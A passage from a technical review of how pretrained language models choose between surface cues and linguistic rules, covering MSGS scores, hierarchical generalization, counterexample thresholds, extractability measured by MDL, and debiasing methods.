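| Title case | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| Average | −0.55 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.10 |

Retrieval seems to raise the average by 0.10 in the larger model, but this gain is doubtful. To test the retrieval models alone, Samuel and colleagues replaced the missing connections with simple linear layers. When they added the same layers to the larger model without retrieval, its average rose from −0.47 to −0.40, although other tests indicated that the layers added no knowledge. They suspect that the high variation in MSGS scores caused this change. Retrieval also made no clear difference at the two smaller model sizes they tested.

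The differences between the cues are much more reliable. As in Warstadt and colleagues' study, every model preferred linguistic features when the competing surface feature was length, and preferred the surface rule when it was title case. Samuel and colleagues observe that length was generally the hardest surface feature for the models to detect, and irregular past-tense verbs the easiest linguistic feature. Of the four linguistic features, irregular verbs also gave both the 98-million-parameter model and BERT their highest average scores. We would expect these results if models favour features that are easier to extract.

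The comparison with BERT is also evidence that the amount of text matters. BERT is only slightly larger than the 98-million-parameter models but learned from about eight times as many words. Its preference shifted most when the cue was the presence of "the", which Warstadt and colleagues also found striking in RoBERTa-base. The models without retrieval had gone through their text roughly a hundred times, so their surface preference probably wasn't due to too few training steps. However, BERT's text also included books, and its design and training procedure were different.

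Samuel and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the grammatical relations between words from the frozen models. The probes got 63% of the relations right for the smallest model, 78% for the larger model without retrieval and 82% for BERT. From the smallest model to the larger one, probe accuracy rose by 15 points but the average LBS by only 0.08. From the larger model to BERT, accuracy rose by only 4 points but the LBS by 0.37. This resembles Warstadt and colleagues' finding that models learn linguistic features well before they prefer them. But the probes measured accuracy, not code length, and tested grammatical relations in general, so the features that matter for MSGS could still be easier to extract from BERT than from the larger model.

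### Questions and passives

In MSGS, a model labels sentences, and some of the cues, such as title case, have little to do with language. In question formation, a model can follow either the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, or the structural (also called hierarchical) rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary.

| Use | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
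| Training | The bird will sing. | Will the bird sing? | Will the bird sing? |
| Training | The bird will see the cat that can't climb. | Will the bird see the cat that can't climb? | Will the bird see the cat that can't climb? |
| Test | The bird that can't fly will sing. | *Can't the bird that fly will sing? | Will the bird that can't fly sing? |

The second training sentence contains two auxiliaries, but the main one still comes first, so the rules agree.

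Researchers have also used passivization, in which a model turns "The bird chased the dog" into "The dog was chased by the bird". A model could do this by moving the object of the verb to the front, or by moving the second noun phrase to the front. These rules give different results for "The bird near the cat chased the dog", where moving the second noun phrase would wrongly put "the cat" first.

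McCoy, Frank and Linzen, whose unpretrained networks varied greatly in how they formed questions, also tested networks on changing past-tense sentences to the present. The networks could make the verb agree with either the subject or the nearest noun. Across both tasks, only networks with tree-structured designs, which receive each sentence's grammatical structure, consistently favoured the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues took this to suggest that a learner needs built-in syntactic structure to generalize as people do.

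Experiments with pretrained models weaken that conclusion. Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from four areas of grammar. BERT adopted the structural rule for yes-or-no questions, for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and for the tense of verbs in embedded clauses. It adopted a linear rule for negative polarity items such as "ever".

The exception fits a later finding by Lovering and colleagues that BERT needed more bits to encode the target feature for negative polarity items than for subject-verb agreement. The two studies used different sentences and surface rules, so this match is only suggestive.

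*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) tested T5 and a similar pretrained transformer, BART, on question formation and passivization in English and German. The pretrained models generalized hierarchically, but models that learned the tasks from scratch did not. None of these transformers had built-in syntactic structure, so this is good evidence that a model can acquire a hierarchical preference from text. But T5 and BART had processed far more words than any child hears, so it remains unclear whether a child could acquire the preference in the same way.

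### Model design and the kind of text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, pretrained their own models to find out which parts of pretraining matter. They found that depth, the number of layers, contributed more to hierarchical generalization than width, and that the number of parameters alone could not explain the results. Pretraining on simpler language, such as speech to children, produced a hierarchical preference with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on Wikipedia or web pages.

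This result casts doubt on any single estimate of how much text is necessary. Warstadt and colleagues' estimate of more than a billion words came from models pretrained mainly on Wikipedia and books, and it might have been lower with simpler text.

Training on speech to children does not always produce this preference, however. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer and a recurrent network on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues report that the transformer gave the hierarchical rule's choice of first auxiliary a higher probability than the linear rule's choice for 26% of the test questions, and the recurrent network did so for 15%. Both therefore favoured the linear rule. The transformer had only four layers, which may have been too few if depth matters as much as Mueller and Linzen found.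 But the two studies also trained their models differently, so depth is only one possible explanation.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that speech to children has mixed effects on how well models learn syntax. In one comparison they cite, GPT-2 models pretrained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on a general grammar test whether the text was conversations with children or Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues (2026) did find a difference between kinds of pretraining text when they tested GPT-2 models on grammatical phenomena from the debate over the poverty of the stimulus. With 10 million words of pretraining text, the models scored 65% after a mixture of mostly speech and 49% after Wikipedia, where guessing would give 50%. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. On the question-formation items, the models did little better than chance with either kind of text.

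These tests check whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. They involve no training on ambiguous examples, so they measure knowledge of grammar more than a preference between rules. For example, the larger ELC-BERT chose the well-formed sentence 94% of the time on the BabyLM Challenge's own test of question word order, but on average it preferred surface rules on MSGS. Mueller and Linzen's finding about simpler text could therefore hold for preferences even if the type of text has little effect on general grammar scores.

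A model's training objective may also matter. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on small artificial datasets. Training them to predict each next word consistently led to hierarchical generalization, whereas training them only to output the transformed version of an input sentence often did not. Some of pretraining's effect may therefore come from learning to predict words, as well as from the amount of natural text.

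### Where the two kinds of test agree

Both kinds of test support the claim that pretraining can make a model more likely to adopt linguistic rules, even when the fine-tuning data stays the same. On MSGS, BERT came much closer to preferring linguistic rules than similar models pretrained on less text. In question formation, pretrained T5 and BART followed a rule that the same kinds of models without pretraining did not.

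The results differ on how strong the effect is. BERT preferred the structural rule in three of Warstadt and Bowman's four areas of grammar but still had a slight surface preference on MSGS. Much of this difference probably comes from the surface rules that competed with the structural ones. To use the linear question rule, a model has to find the first auxiliary, whereas the title case in MSGS is visible in almost every word, so a model with a fairly strong tendency to use grammatical structure could still rely on title case.

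Relative extractability would explain this difference, but neither the MSGS studies nor the question-formation experiments measured it, because they did not calculate MDLs for the two competing features. The control tasks and grammar probes come closest, but they measure only final performance. Ahuja and colleagues compared the simplicity of grammars and found that transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar was the simplest description of the training data. However, their measure applies to grammars that describe a dataset, not to features inside a pretrained model.

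Mueller and Linzen's models would be well suited to testing directly whether simpler text produces a hierarchical preference by making the main clause's auxiliary easier to extract. If it does, pretraining on speech to children should lower the MDL of the main clause's auxiliary relative to that of the first auxiliary, and should lower it more than pretraining on the same amount of Wikipedia does.

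## How many counterexamples override a surface cue

More pretraining can change which rule a model adopts, but a developer who fine-tunes an existing model can usually change only the fine-tuning data. One option is to add counterexamples, and sometimes very few are enough. In one MSGS task, ten counterexamples among 10,000 sentences led RoBERTa-base to adopt the linguistic rule instead of the title-case rule, which would still have labelled 99.9% of the training data correctly.

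### How a few examples can dominate the loss

Training minimises cross-entropy loss rather than the number of errors, and this loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model always assigns 99% probability to the label the cue predicts. With ten counterexamples in 10,000 examples, its loss is as follows.

| Examples | Number | Probability given to the correct label | Bits each | Total bits |
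|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue is right | 9,990 | 0.99 | 0.0145 | 145 |
| The cue is wrong | 10 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 66 |

The counterexamples are 0.1% of the data but account for about 31% of the loss.

At first, the model still becomes more confident in the cue. Each example pushes on the model's output in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. The ten counterexamples push with a strength of 0.99 each, or 9.9 in total. The other examples push in the opposite direction with a strength of only 0.01 each, but 99.9 in total. The two forces balance when the model's confidence reaches 99.9%. By then the total loss has fallen from 211 to 114 bits, and the counterexamples account for 87% of it.

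From that point, the model cannot reduce the loss by changing its confidence in the cue, only by finding something that distinguishes the counterexamples from the other examples. The target feature distinguishes them perfectly, so learning it would save all 114 bits, compared with none in fully ambiguous data.

### Other ways to fit the exceptions

A model could also save those bits without learning the target feature. It could memorise the ten sentences or learn a second surface cue that happens to pick them out. In MNLI, for example, a rule about negation would pick out about half of the pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. If the target feature is hard to extract, the model may learn one of these solutions first.

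*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how, when a model combines a spurious correlation with memorised exceptions, the training loss reaches zero and learning stops before the model has found a better pattern. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons. Those neurons strongly affected accuracy on the exceptional training examples but hardly affected accuracy on the others. The network still did poorly on exceptional examples in the test set.

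Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for using its parameters to memorise exceptions, and even the smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters. If training did penalise this, memorising would gain little, because specifying which ten of 10,000 examples are exceptions takes about 111 bits, nearly as many as the 114 bits it saves.

The network also starts learning the cue before the target feature. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves, for a simplified network, that if the group of examples that fit the cue is large enough, training amplifies the cue's influence at every early step. If the cue is also less noisy than the target feature, it almost entirely determines the network's output for most examples in the class. The counterexamples then have to change a rule the network has already learned.

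### Trading one weak rule for another

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested how the number and kind of counterexamples affect a network's choice. They used number sequences with the same cue (the presence of a 2) and the same four targets as Lovering and colleagues' later study. They added cue-only and target-only counterexamples to 200,000 ambiguous sequences, testing every combination of ten quantities of each kind, from 0 to 100,000. They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks, none of them pretrained.

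With the easiest target, whether the sequence contains a 1, the networks learned the right rule even with one cue-only sequence for every 10,000 sequences with both features. The target measured as hardest was whether two neighbouring numbers are equal. For this target, the networks generally failed even with as many cue-only sequences as sequences with both features. They stopped relying on the cue but did not use the target feature correctly. The exceptions were runs whose training data also had many target-only sequences.

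Small numbers of counterexamples could make a network less accurate on some kinds of sequence. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 target-only sequences, or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on target-only and "both" sequences but stayed flat or fell on the other two kinds, which the network should reject. This would be expected if the network had merely become more willing to accept sequences without the cue. With more counterexamples, accuracy rose on all four kinds together, which is impossible for a network that relies only on the cue.

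Tests that used only examples like the added ones would therefore have shown an improvement before this network had learned the target feature. Similarly, the MSGS models pretrained on a million words stopped relying on title case but did not start using the rule about irregular verbs.

Each kind of counterexample mostly improved accuracy on test sequences of the same kind. In a regression over all the runs, adding cue-only counterexamples improved accuracy on cue-only sequences (a standardised coefficient of 0.37) but had no significant effect on target-only sequences (0.03). For the hardest target, when the training data contained at most ten target-only sequences, adding cue-only ones did not reduce errors on target-only tests, however many were added.

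### Four hundred swapped sentences

Jha and colleagues' networks had to learn every feature from scratch. A pretrained model may already represent the target feature and need only fine-tuning examples that teach it to use that feature. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) call this the *missed connection* hypothesis. They contrast it with *representational inadequacy*, the hypothesis that BERT fails on HANS because it lacks the necessary syntactic information. If the missed connection hypothesis is correct, a few examples of one construction should improve BERT's performance on others too.

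Each counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut paired a sentence from MNLI with a version that swapped its subject and object. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." BERT was fine-tuned 15 times on each of three versions of the MNLI training data, which had 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs added. The 405 pairs are about 0.1% of the training set.

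The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs with full word overlap. Guessing would score 50%.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap gives the wrong answer, all types | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Overlap gives the right answer, all types | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

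Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84% throughout. The improvement on relative clauses is good evidence for a missed connection, because the added pairs came from a different construction. BERT probably could not have learned to interpret relative clauses from a few hundred swapped sentences unless it had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

BERT's results on passive sentences suggest that part of the improvement may have come from a new shortcut, which is to accept an inference if the nouns stay in the same order. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT still accepted 87% of invalid inferences such as the one from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". It accepted only 67% of the valid ones, in which the two nouns change places. Without the added pairs, it had accepted nearly all of both. The shortcut can't explain all of the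 improvement, because many of the relative-clause pairs that BERT learned to reject keep their nouns in order. Min and colleagues themselves suggest that BERT's representations of passives may be too weak for a small number of examples to bring out.

BERT's accuracy on pairs where the overlap shortcut works also fell by 19 points. A model that had fully adopted the target feature should still have classified these pairs correctly.

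The form of the counterexamples mattered too. Another version of the experiment paired the swapped sentence with the original MNLI premise instead of with its own unswapped form. The same number of pairs (1,215) raised accuracy only to 44%, compared with 73% for the first kind of pair. This is probably because the original premise often lacks some of the swapped sentence's words, so many of these pairs were not counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help.

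### Counterexamples already in the data

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that the few counterexamples already present in natural datasets explain why pretrained models do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch. They found 727 pairs in MNLI with full word overlap but no entailment. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261; the two studies may have matched words differently.)

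To test their explanation, they removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Every pretrained model's accuracy on HANS fell as more pairs were removed, and most models were near chance once 6.4% were removed. The 6.4% appears to be of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy. So the pretrained models had depended on the high-overlap examples, probably including many with incomplete overlap as well as the 727.

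Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise well from rare patterns in the fine-tuning data but do not extrapolate to patterns missing from it. This is true of their datasets but not in general, because Lovering and colleagues found pairs of features for which BERT rejected cue-only sentences without having trained on any. The two findings are compatible if word overlap is easier for these models to extract than the structure that HANS tests.

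The effect of the counterexamples also depended on how long training lasted. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. With no new counterexamples, HANS accuracy reached 62.5% after up to 20 passes, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. The training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

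BERT's accuracy on similar held-out pairs improved as the training loss fell, which should not have happened if it had only been memorising these examples. Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models don't overfit to such rare examples. Perhaps pretraining makes the target feature so easy to extract that using it is quicker than memorising.

Their second task suggests that this depends on the feature. They fine-tuned models to recognise paraphrases on QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs, and tested them on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning (such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"). QQP contains 247 such counterexamples, but pretraining barely helped. RoBERTa-base scored 42.6% on PAWS, and a BERT model without pretraining scored 40.6%.

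Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with the full set. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. These learning curves loosely resemble an MDL measurement, although Tu and colleagues did not calculate code lengths. The curves fit the idea that a model needs more counterexamples when the target feature takes longer to learn.

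### Number or share

Researchers usually report counterexamples as a percentage of the training set, but the same percentage can mean very different numbers.

| Training set | Examples | Number at 0.1% | Number at 1% | Bits saved by the target at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues, English sentences | 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 23 |
| MSGS | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 114 |
| Lovering and colleagues, number sequences | 200,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,282 |

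The last column repeats the earlier calculation for a model that relies on the cue exactly as much as the data justify. The calculation assumes the cue is equally reliable when present and when absent, which slightly overstates the saving in Lovering and colleagues' data.

For *k* counterexamples among *N* examples, where *k* is a small share of *N*, the saving is approximately

*k* × log₂(2.72 × *N* / *k*)

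In the compression model of Marty and colleagues, a network switches from the surface cue to the target rule once the saving in bits exceeds the difference between the two rules' description lengths. With ten counterexamples among 10,000 examples, the target rule saves 114 bits. Adding 90,000 ambiguous examples cuts the counterexamples' share to a tenth of what it was, but the saving rises slightly, to 147 bits. Adding 90 more counterexamples as well restores the original share and raises the saving to 1,141 bits. In this model, the number of counterexamples therefore matters much more than their share.

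However, the share of counterexamples determines how often one appears during training. Lovering and colleagues processed 128 examples per update, so at a rate of 0.1% a counterexample appeared about once every eight updates in both of their experiments. But the English models were trained on the same two counterexample sentences repeatedly, which are easy to memorise, while the number networks were trained on 200 different sequences.

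There is also experimental evidence that the share of exceptions matters. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image datasets to study networks much larger than necessary to fit their training data. When they discarded some of the examples that fit the cue, the networks had low error on the exceptions, even though the number of exceptions stayed the same. Keeping all the examples and giving each exception more weight in the loss did not work for these networks.

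Sagawa and colleagues attribute the problem to a preference for solutions that memorise fewer examples. If the target feature is noisy, a network that uses it still has to memorise the examples it gets wrong, and a large dataset has more of these. The network can then memorise less by following the cue and memorising a few exceptions. The effect may be weaker in the constructed language datasets, where the target feature predicts every label, so a network that uses it has no exceptions to memorise.

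However, in one of Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose even though counterexamples became a much smaller share of the training data. They fine-tuned BERT on QQP together with three natural language inference datasets, which added about 970,000 examples, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. It fell to 38.2% when they removed just 228 of QQP's counterexamples, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. A few hundred examples in well over a million were therefore responsible for most of the gain. But the extra data also taught BERT to compare sentences, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of diluting the counterexamples.

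None of these studies varies the share of counterexamples in a language model's training data while holding everything else fixed. Jha and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their turning point is a share of 1% or a count of 2,000, because they always started with 200,000 sequences. Until a study separates the two, a threshold is hard to interpret without the size of the training set.

### Evidence from newer work

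The models in these language experiments date from 2020 or earlier and have at most a few hundred million parameters. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested a related problem in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which were fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. These examples are somewhat like counterexamples, since a spurious correlation may suggest an answer that the model should not give. The stronger the correlation in the training data, the less often the models refused to answer questions about unfamiliar people. Larger models did no better, though a billion parameters is still small by current standards.

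*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) examines large language models on question answering, mathematics and following instructions. In one example, correct answers in the training data tend to mention a year, so a model might learn to prefer answers that mention one. The study compares training sets with 10% and 90% spurious data. This comparison shows how models respond to a large change in the data, but the two rates are too far apart to locate a threshold near 1%.

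### The rule that requires both features

*One-sided* counterexamples have the cue without the target. They cannot rule out the *conjunction rule*, under which a model accepts a sentence only if it has both features. The table compares this rule with the other two.

| Kind of example | Cue rule | Target rule | Conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | accept | accept | accept |
| Neither | reject | reject | reject |
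| Cue only | accept | reject | reject |
| Target only | reject | accept | reject |

One-sided training data contain only the first three kinds of example, so the target rule and the conjunction rule fit the data equally well, no matter how many counterexamples there are.

Lovering and colleagues had no target-only English sentences for training or testing, so a model that followed the conjunction rule would have passed their adoption threshold with a perfect F-score. For instance, BERT might have learned to accept "ever" only when the context permits it and the sentence also contains "no" or "not". It would then wrongly reject "Few students ever resigned", but the test contained no such sentences.

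The results on number sequences, where Lovering and colleagues did test target-only examples, show that this concern is realistic. With the harder targets, the networks eventually classified the "both" sequences well but not the target-only ones. Jha and colleagues found the same pattern for their two hardest targets. With enough cue-only counterexamples, their networks classified the other three kinds of sequence perfectly but never reached high accuracy on target-only ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that the networks had begun to use the target feature but still rejected everything without the cue.

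The problem is probably less serious for pretrained models when the target feature is easy to extract. The conjunction rule is more complex than the target rule because it requires a model to detect both features, and a model that readily detects the target gains little by also checking for the cue. But the problem could affect the pairs with low relative extractability, which needed the most counterexamples. It also affects how to interpret the correlation with the adoption threshold. MDL(*t*) is measured indirectly, by how hard it is to separate "both" sentences from cue-only ones, and a model needs that distinction for either rule. The correlation might therefore predict when a model stops relying on the cue alone, rather than when it stops relying on the cue altogether.

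Natural datasets are less prone to this problem. Full word overlap is so rare in MNLI that most entailment pairs must lack it, and these pairs count against a rule that requires both overlap and entailment. Min and colleagues' counterexamples were all of one kind, but the rest of the training set already contained the other kind.

The *two-sided* counterexamples that Warstadt and colleagues used in MSGS contradict the conjunction rule. A model that followed the rule anyway would have an LBS of zero, but on Lovering and colleagues' test it would count as having adopted the target feature.

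The thresholds from the two studies therefore measure different things. Lovering and colleagues' threshold is the rate at which a model learns to reject cue-only sentences, while the switch in MSGS also requires it to accept target-only ones. A rate of 1% means about 20 counterexamples in the first study, all of one kind, and 100 in the second, divided between two kinds. MSGS also tests models on new sentence templates, which makes its test harder to pass. If a model needs 1% in one study and 5% in the other, this does not show that it preferred the cue more strongly in the second case.

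Fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on MSGS with only cue-only counterexamples would show how much this matters. If the model adopted the conjunction rule, it would correctly reject the cue-only test sentences but still wrongly reject the target-only ones.

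## Whether extractability causes the choice

Relative extractability predicts fairly well which rule a pretrained model adopts, but Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that it causes the choice. They measured extractability in the pretrained model before fine-tuning it on the ambiguous data, so the choice of rule cannot have influenced the measurement. A third factor could still have influenced both. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is very common in English and usually holds between nearby words, whereas filler-gap dependencies are rarer and often span long distances. Frequent exposure to agreement during pretraining might make it easy to extract and, through a separate mechanism, also make a model more likely to rely on it.

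Whether extractability causes the choice matters to anyone who wants to change which rule a model learns. If it does, making the target feature easier to extract should lead the model to adopt the target rule with fewer counterexamples. If extractability only accompanies the real cause, making the feature easier to extract might change nothing.

### Two accounts of what pretraining changes

On MSGS, RoBERTa needed much more pretraining to prefer linguistic features than to detect them. Two accounts could explain this gap. On the *extractability account*, a linguistic feature keeps getting easier to extract long after a classifier can detect it almost perfectly, and the model starts to prefer it once it is easy enough to extract relative to the surface cue. On the *learned-preference account*, which Warstadt and colleagues favour, a model learns to represent a feature early in pretraining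 and only later learns that features of this kind matter in language.

The MSGS control tasks cannot distinguish between these accounts because they measure only how well a model detects a feature at the end of fine-tuning, not how quickly it learned to detect it.

The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Before fine-tuning, experimenters attach a new output layer with random weights, so a pretrained model has no existing rule for choosing between features. Its preference has to come from how its weights respond to training. If information about the main verb dominated the vectors that reach the output layer, the model would learn the main-verb rule quickly from ambiguous data, which would look like a preference. It would also learn the feature quickly in isolation, which would give a low MDL. "Preference" and "extractability" would then be two names for the same property.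 The accounts make different predictions only if a model favours one of two competing features in a way that the features' separate code lengths don't reflect.

### Code lengths for the same RoBERTas

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the extractability account, since they computed code lengths for the same thirteen models. Because of the MSGS results, they expected MDL to keep improving with more pretraining after probe accuracy levelled off. They found no obvious difference between the two curves, and both changed little after 100 million words.

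Taken at face value, this counts against the extractability account. If linguistic features are about as easy to extract after 100 million words as they ever get, their extractability can't explain why RoBERTa's preference changes between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

However, Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may not separate how much information a model has about a feature from how accessible that information is. In their results, the loss that remained after a probe had trained on all the data varied much more between models than the extra code length from learning did, so this loss largely determined the total code length. The MDL curve would therefore have resembled the accuracy curve even if features had kept getting easier to learn.

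The learning cost alone isn't a reliable measure either. It was generally lowest for models with random weights, from which the probe learned almost nothing. A low learning cost can therefore mean either that a feature is very easy to learn or that the probe hardly learned it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer measures could lead to a different conclusion. One of these, by Whitney and colleagues, counts only the loss above a fixed target.

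To combine their results, they rescaled each task so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1, which could also hide a late change. Suppose that a feature takes 1,000 bits to encode with a random model, 30 bits after 100 million words of pretraining and 10 bits after 30 billion. The 100-million-word model would score 0.98, so the curve would look flat from there on. But MDL(*t*) would have fallen by two-thirds, and if MDL(*s*) stayed the same, relative extractability would have tripled. Such a large late drop is unlikely for features that a probe never learns perfectly, but more plausible for features like those in MSGS, which determine the label exactly.

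The biggest gap is that Zhang and colleagues measured no surface cues. Relative extractability can rise because the target feature gets easier to extract or because the cue gets harder to extract, and there is some evidence that pretraining can make a cue harder to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov probed a single frozen vector from BERT for several properties of sentences. Between a network with random weights and pretrained BERT, compression for verb tense rose from 1.48 to 3.05, so tense became easier to extract, while compression for sentence length, a surface cue, fell from 3.0 to 2.19.

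Sentence length is also the cue that RoBERTa models mostly ignored on MSGS. If pretraining keeps making some surface cues less accessible after a billion words, a model's preference could change even if its linguistic features have stopped improving. But Mendelson and Belinkov compared an untrained network with a fully pretrained one, so their figures don't show when the change happened.

Zhang and colleagues' results therefore weaken the simplest version of the extractability account, in which linguistic features keep getting much easier to extract throughout pretraining. But the researchers did not test relative extractability. They also probed frozen representations, used different linguistic features from those in MSGS, and note that a preference between competing features may not correspond straightforwardly to MDL.

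### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A direct test would compute both code lengths for each of the 20 MSGS pairs in all thirteen models, without freezing the weights, and compare the ratios with the models' linguistic bias scores. The program that generated MSGS can produce all four kinds of sentence, so experimenters could measure MDL(*t*) directly, from target-only and "neither" sentences. With ten probes per code length, this would take 13 × 20 × 2 × 10 = 5,200 training runs for each random seed. That is more than the original study took, but most would be very short.

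| Comparison | Extractability account | Learned-preference account |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with the same relative extractability but different amounts of pretraining | Similar LBS | Higher LBS for the model with more pretraining |
| One feature pair, before and after more pretraining | LBS rises only if relative extractability rises | LBS can rise while relative extractability stays the same |

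Measurement error could make the learned-preference account look better supported than it is. If the ratios are noisy, the amount of pretraining will help predict LBS even when extractability is the only cause, because the amount of pretraining carries information about the true ratio that the measured ratio lacks. The experimenters would therefore need to run several seeds for each code length and estimate how much the ratios vary.

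This study would still be correlational. To test causation, Lovering and colleagues suggest *intermediate-task training*, which means training a pretrained model on a different task before fine-tuning it on the ambiguous one. They cite work by Merchant and colleagues (2020) suggesting that training on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, might make syntactic features easier to extract. Experimenters could measure MDL(*s*) and MDL(*t*) before and after the parsing stage, then check whether the model needs fewer counterexamples than one trained for the same number of steps on an unrelated task.

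The intermediate task could also teach the model to prefer syntax, since it rewards the use of syntax. To help separate this effect from that of extractability, one version of the task could omit the surface cue and another could include it at random, so that the model can learn that the cue is irrelevant. If both versions change the two code lengths by the same amount but only the second changes which rule the model adopts, something other than extractability must be responsible.

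### Cues that models represent but don't rely on

Mendelson and Belinkov studied *debiasing* methods, which alter training so that a model relies less on a surface cue. They found that these methods made the cue more accessible in the model's representations. If extractability caused models to use a feature, one might expect the cue to become less accessible.

Most of the methods they tested use a second, deliberately weak model, which tends to pick up surface cues because it has few parameters, limited training data or access only to the cues themselves. In the method called debiased focal loss, training multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

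(1 − *p*)^γ

Here *p* is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, an example's weight is 0.05², or 0.0025, if *p* is 0.95. If *p* is only 0.2, the weight is 0.8², or 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the surface cues mislead the weak model.

Mendelson and Belinkov applied several such methods to BERT on natural language inference and then probed the fine-tuned models for full word overlap. The table gives some of their results for MNLI. Higher compression means word overlap is easier to extract, and higher accuracy means the model relies on it less.

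| Fine-tuning method | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 64% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75% |
| Same, with both models trained together | 4.9 | 74% |

Every debiasing method tested on MNLI made BERT more accurate on these pairs and made word overlap easier to extract. Strengthening debiased focal loss by increasing γ from 1 to 4 made word overlap still more extractable. The study also tested a narrower cue, in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. Across both cues and two datasets, the correlations between a method's gain in accuracy and the cue's extractability ranged from 0.36 to 0.75. Each correlation covers only seven or eight models, so the exact values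 mean little.

On SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, however, two methods improved accuracy on HANS without making word overlap more extractable than ordinary fine-tuning did. For negation words on MNLI, the correlation was −0.26, because some methods made the cue more extractable without improving accuracy on difficult examples. Debiasing therefore doesn't always make a cue more extractable, but a model can stop relying on a cue while still representing it.

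The training method may partly explain this. In the product-of-experts method, training combines the predictions of the weak model and the main model, and the main model has to correct the combined prediction where the weak model is wrong. Information about when the misleading cue is present helps it do this. Mendelson and Belinkov also suggest that some information about a cue may be useful in its own right. For example, a model has to represent negation words to handle negation.

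The results offer little support for another possibility, that debiasing works by making linguistic features easier to extract than the cue. After debiasing, average compression was 2.52 for tense and 1.96 for whether the subject is singular, compared with 2.38 and 1.83 after ordinary fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov describe the differences across their linguistic tasks as very subtle and mostly within the variation between runs.

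*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a similar separation between what probes can recover and what a task requires. Probes for tense and for the number of the subject and object did about equally well whether or not the model's training task required the property. The models learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained word vectors can't explain the result.

In a synthetic version of the experiment, the property was whether a string contains a certain character. One dataset was fully ambiguous because this property explained the labels as completely as another rule did. A probe that recovers properties whether or not a model needs them can't show which of the two rules the model learned from that dataset.

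### Extractability before and after fine-tuning

These findings are compatible with Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns how extractable each feature is *before* fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov's models all started from the same pretrained BERT, so each feature was equally extractable in all of them at that point. Under the hypothesis, any difference in the models' behaviour therefore comes from the other factor, the evidence against the cue.

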